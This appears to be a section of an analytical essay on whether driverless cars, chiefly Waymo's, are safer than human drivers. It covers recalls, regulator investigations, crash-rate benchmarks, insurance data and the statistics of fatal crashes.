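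A safety case is the best reply to Shladover because it does not depend on any one method being sufficient. Gottschalk and colleagues agree that direct statistical proof is infeasible, but they accept that indirect arguments can be reasonable if someone carefully checks their assumptions. However, a safety case only organises the evidence. If the simulations are unrepresentative or the detectors fail together, a well-organised argument will still reach the wrong conclusion. Whether a risk is "unreasonable" is also a judgement, made by a company that wants to release the product. According to Brookings, in July 2024 no level of American government required a company to make the case that its cars were reasonably safe.

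### Failures in service

Crashes and recalls show which faults got past the developers' checks. A single case can establish that a fault exists and how it works, but not how often it occurs or whether the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, because both also depend on the miles driven without trouble. One company's failure is weak evidence about another's system.

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her. Cruise explained in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the car's software then misclassified the impact as a collision from the side. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after many collisions, so it moved off again and dragged her forward, 20 feet according to Brookings.

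After reviewing its driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 test cars would take between five months and four and a half years to drive that far. Shladover worried about faults like this, which are rare enough for road testing to miss and dangerous when they happen. The recall covered software going back to October 2021. Simulation helped Cruise analyse the fault, but its engineers knew what to simulate only after the crash.

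On 16 October, after reports of two crashes involving pedestrians, including this one, NHTSA began to investigate whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around people on foot. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), which closed the investigation, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in collisions and three in injuries. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the case after the recall because Cruise had shut down, and did not determine whether the cars had been careful enough.

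American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. The cars had a long-standing feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. Waymo's August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and as a result it sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus. The feature and the change each had a sensible purpose, but their combination caused the fault, and such interactions make software updates hard to verify.

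Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. It released a correction between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation", and reported no collisions. But Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the known incidents had happened after the correction. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem.

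The later incidents may have had different causes. The National Transportation Safety Board described one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The software had requested help at the right moment, but the worker gave the wrong answer, so checking the software alone would not have prevented the incident. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026.

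In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. One would expect such clusters when every car runs the same software and meets the same unfamiliar layout.

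Waymo updated the software in June and returned to freeways. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after more construction-zone incidents came to light, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. It then filed a new recall over closed lanes, for which it did not yet have a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. A second recall, over officers directing traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). In 2016, Shladover had listed traffic police among the hard cases.

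In another case, a car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it anyway. Waymo first responded by narrowing the operational design domain to keep cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This is an advantage of Level 4, because a company can withdraw from conditions its system handles badly without first repairing the software, although it still has to find out which conditions those are.

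On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

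Waymo said its system detected the child immediately and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026). According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report pointed out that this was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

Even if the model is right, it only compares reactions after the child has appeared, and a computer should do well at that. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the hour, the school and the children nearby. A careful human driver might have slowed to 10 mph on seeing parents dropping off children, and then the 14 mph comparison would not apply. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

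## Crash records of driverless cars on public roads

In 2017, Shladover claimed that automated cars were less safe than human drivers. He based this on Waymo's test cars, which covered about 9,000 km between critical events, while human drivers covered about 3 million km between injury crashes, or 333 times as far. But the critical events were presumably occasions when the test driver had to take over from the automation, and most of those would have ended harmlessly. Comparing them with injury crashes requires knowing how many would have injured someone if the driver had done nothing. If it was fewer than one in 333, the cars were already safer in 2017 than his figure for human drivers.

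Driverless service removes this difficulty, because nobody in the car can prevent the crash.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo's latest figures, which Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported in September, run to the end of June 2026. Waymo counts 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares three kinds of crash with a human benchmark, regardless of fault:

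| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |

The top row counts crashes in which police recorded at least one person as incapacitated or killed. The percentages imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Three is a small number, but the gap is wide enough to show a large reduction. If the benchmark is treated as known, an exact 95% interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%.

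Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes over 170 million miles in March and a 94% reduction over 220 million miles in June. Each figure implies a total of about three serious crashes, so the fleet seems to have driven the additional 50 million miles without another.

Waymo supplies the mileage and does the analysis. The crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it requests police reports to classify the serious crashes. If it cannot get a police report in time, it marks the case "unknown", which could make its result in the top row look slightly better than it is. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

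The human benchmark comes from police crash records for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, with more weight on the districts where its cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, to match how Waymo counts its own. For injuries of any severity, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the other two benchmarks for unreported crashes.

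### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, paid for a study by its own researchers, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Automated-car companies reported all their crashes to the government, even trivial ones, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. To make the records comparable, the researchers removed the trivial automated crashes rather than adding an estimate of the missing human ones.

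Three reviewers read the incident narratives in the federal data from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. At least two of the three had to agree. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 159 met this standard, including doubtful cases. Waymo cars without a driver had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles.

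That makes 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas with freeways left out. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The cities differ a lot:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
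| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result means very little, because Waymo's cars had two crashes over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have 1.9. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) rounds this to 4% higher than the human rate.

In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes against about 38 expected, and the true reduction could be anything from 4% to 58%. The human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. If the city's streets are more dangerous than the region's, as one would expect, the comparison understates the reduction.

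The study also provides evidence about false alarms, which would lead other drivers to run into the back of the car. Waymo's cars were rear-ended in two-vehicle crashes at a rate 40% lower than human drivers, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. They ran into the car ahead at a rate 91% lower, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

These results depend on narratives that the companies wrote and mileage that Waymo volunteered. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is also subjective, as Teoh and colleagues admit. But only a very large error would remove the overall result. Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage threefold, or the researchers to have discarded two real crashes for each one they kept.

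### How much the choice of benchmark matters

The same crash record can look bad or very good depending on the benchmark. The table compares Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with five human rates. The first three are based on NHTSA's national estimate for 2024.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| National, counting crashes | 0.51 | 31% higher |
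| National, counting vehicles (about 1.8 per crash) | 0.92 | 27% lower |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 1.35 | 50% lower |
| IIHS: four urban areas, counting vehicles, no correction | 1.49 | 55% lower |
| Waymo: weighted local streets, corrected | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The top row mistakenly compares crashes with vehicles, an easy error to make with official statistics. The IIHS row is a harsh but defensible test, because it compares every injury in Waymo's reports, however slight, with only those injuries in human drivers' crashes that were reported to police. Waymo still does much better. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes would raise it to about 2.2. Most of the remaining gap between that figure and 3.77 is probably due to the extra weight Waymo gives to busy districts.

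It is therefore much more certain that Waymo's cars reduce crashes than by how much. Waymo's public claim that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries is too confident. With the IIHS benchmark, the same record gives about 220 avoided crashes.

Insurance claims are useful because they do not depend on anyone calling the police. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to study liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. According to Waymo's summary, property damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Liability claims also reflect who was to blame, so claim rates measure something slightly different from crash rates. The study supports the other two studies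 with a different kind of data on human drivers, though Waymo's involvement means it is not independent.

### David Zipper's case that the question is unsettled

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) reports the doubts of several researchers. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that companies controlled what they released. Waymo pointed to its published data. The IIHS study, published six months later, is a better answer to these doubts, though it covers only one company and only the period through 2024.

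Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark only partly corrects for this. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. A fifth of the human drivers' crashes, but none of Waymo's, happened on roads with limits above 45 mph. These shares reflect both where and how people and Waymo drive, but they show that the two groups drove on different mixes of roads. Speed matters most for severe injuries, so the objection applies more to serious crashes than to minor ones.

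Zipper also raises the issue of empty cars. Koopman estimated that robotaxis run half their miles empty and half with one passenger, while a taxi carries one person half the time and two the other half. Robotaxis would then average 0.5 occupants and taxis 1.5, so he would expect only a third as much harm to occupants in robotaxis. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Nobody was hurt in 81% of the crashes with empty Waymos, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board.

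An injury is less likely when a car is empty, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty seats cannot explain most of the reduction in injury crashes. The public also benefits when a crash injures nobody because the car was empty, although this is not evidence of safer driving.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, has argued that safety estimates should account for the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo answered that outside auditors had approved its remote assistance. The crash record measures the cars and their remote helpers together, which is the system passengers and pedestrians encounter, but it cannot show how safe the cars would be with fewer helpers. Liu and Koopman also objected to pooling data from different software versions, and Koopman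 would "reset the odometer" after major updates.

Zipper's last argument is that attractive robotaxis will increase driving and so might not reduce deaths, even if each trip is safer. Waymo replies that traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased. This understates Waymo's case, because at 18% of the human injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before injuries rose. Nobody can do this calculation for deaths, because the ratio of Waymo's death rate to the human rate is unknown.

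### The test on deaths

Waymo agrees with Zipper that it has driven too few miles to support conclusions about deaths alone. It publishes no separate fatality comparison, so the number of fatal crashes has to come from other sources.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a driverless car in the federal data to the end of 2024. Zipper counted two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars by January 2026, and wrote that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco, and the other was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. In the Tempe crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that had slowed to turn and was yielding to a pedestrian, according to a copy of the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that another car then hit the motorcyclist.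 It reviews 78 crashes up to mid-March 2026 and includes no other death.

The best available count is therefore two deaths. Waymo's total by June 2026 was three serious crashes, so at most one more could have been fatal, unless a police report was missing. Both deaths should be included in the comparison even if Waymo was not at fault, because the statistics for human drivers also include those who were not at fault.

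At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2024, one would expect 3.3 deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet exactly that deadly would have none about 4% of the time, one or none 16% of the time, and two or fewer 37% of the time. Only a record of zero would have been significant at the 5% level. Other benchmarks give different answers:

| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 271 million miles | Chance of two or fewer | Largest significant count |
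|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 2.8 | 48% | Not even zero |
| US deaths, 2024 | about 1.2 | 3.3 | 37% | 0 |
| US drivers in fatal crashes, 2011 | 1.48 | 4.0 | 24% | 0 |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, IIHS's four urban areas without freeways | 2.2 | 6.0 | 6% | 1 |

The bottom row matches Waymo's record best, since it counts vehicles and leaves out freeways. It is based on 4,895 involvements of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. Against this benchmark, Waymo's two fatal crashes fall just short of statistical significance. But the benchmark includes fast roads that Waymo rarely used, so it is probably too lenient. If one more of Waymo's serious crashes had been fatal, for a total of three, the chance of so few at the human rate would be 15%.

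Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, used the same two crashes to reach a result unfavourable to Waymo. He divided the 127 million miles Waymo had then driven by two, which gives one death per 64 million miles, against about 80 million for American drivers. But a fleet with exactly the American rate would have about a 47% chance of two or more deaths over that distance. If the count was still two in June 2026, the same division gives one death per 136 million miles, and Waymo looks better than average. Because the result reverses so easily, it cannot show whether Waymo is safer than average, and Raifman agreed that the mileage was too low for clear conclusions.

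Koopman thinks that clear comparisons will need about 2 billion miles, which is reasonable for the national benchmark of 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If Waymo's fatal crashes continued at two per 271 million miles, it would have about 15 by then, compared with the 24 expected at the benchmark rate. A fleet with the benchmark rate would have about a 3% chance of 15 or fewer. At the 17 million miles a month that Waymo drove in the spring of 2026, reaching 2 billion would take more than eight years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner. Against the local rate of 2.2, three fatal crashes in 400 million miles would be enough for a clear comparison, and Waymo could reach that distance in early 2027.

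Waymo's researchers have produced indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating their software in place of one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids common human errors such as speeding, but not that it avoids errors only a machine would make, because a sample of human crashes contains no such errors.

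### Roads, drivers and companies outside the record

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a separate test and suspended freeway driving in November. By August it was deploying cars in 15 American cities, where The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes them meeting situations they were not prepared for. A good record in Phoenix is some reason to expect a good one in a new city. But none of the five areas gets appreciable snow, so their records provide no direct evidence of how safely the cars drive on ice.

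The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. In October 2025 a Waymo strayed onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. Two vehicles collided as one tried to get round it, and a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Police data do not count untouched vehicles either, so the method is fair, but it misses a kind of harm that cautious machines may cause more often than people. Understanding AI found that most of Waymo's own mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

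A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. A rough adjustment is to remove 30% of the expected serious crashes, because drunk-driving crashes account for 30% of road deaths nationally. That leaves about 41 expected crashes, and Waymo had three. If half were removed, Waymo's count would still be 90% lower than expected. The same 30% cut would lower the most favourable benchmark for deaths from 6.0 to 4.2 and raise the chance of two or fewer deaths to 21%.

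Too little data is public to judge other companies' records. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, but Cruise published no usable mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate. Zoox and Tesla do not publish their driverless mileage either, and Tesla redacts the crash narratives in its federal reports. Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government releases no crash data. Shladover told Understanding AI that in China "government censors take down any posting" by the public about such cars crashing or having problems.
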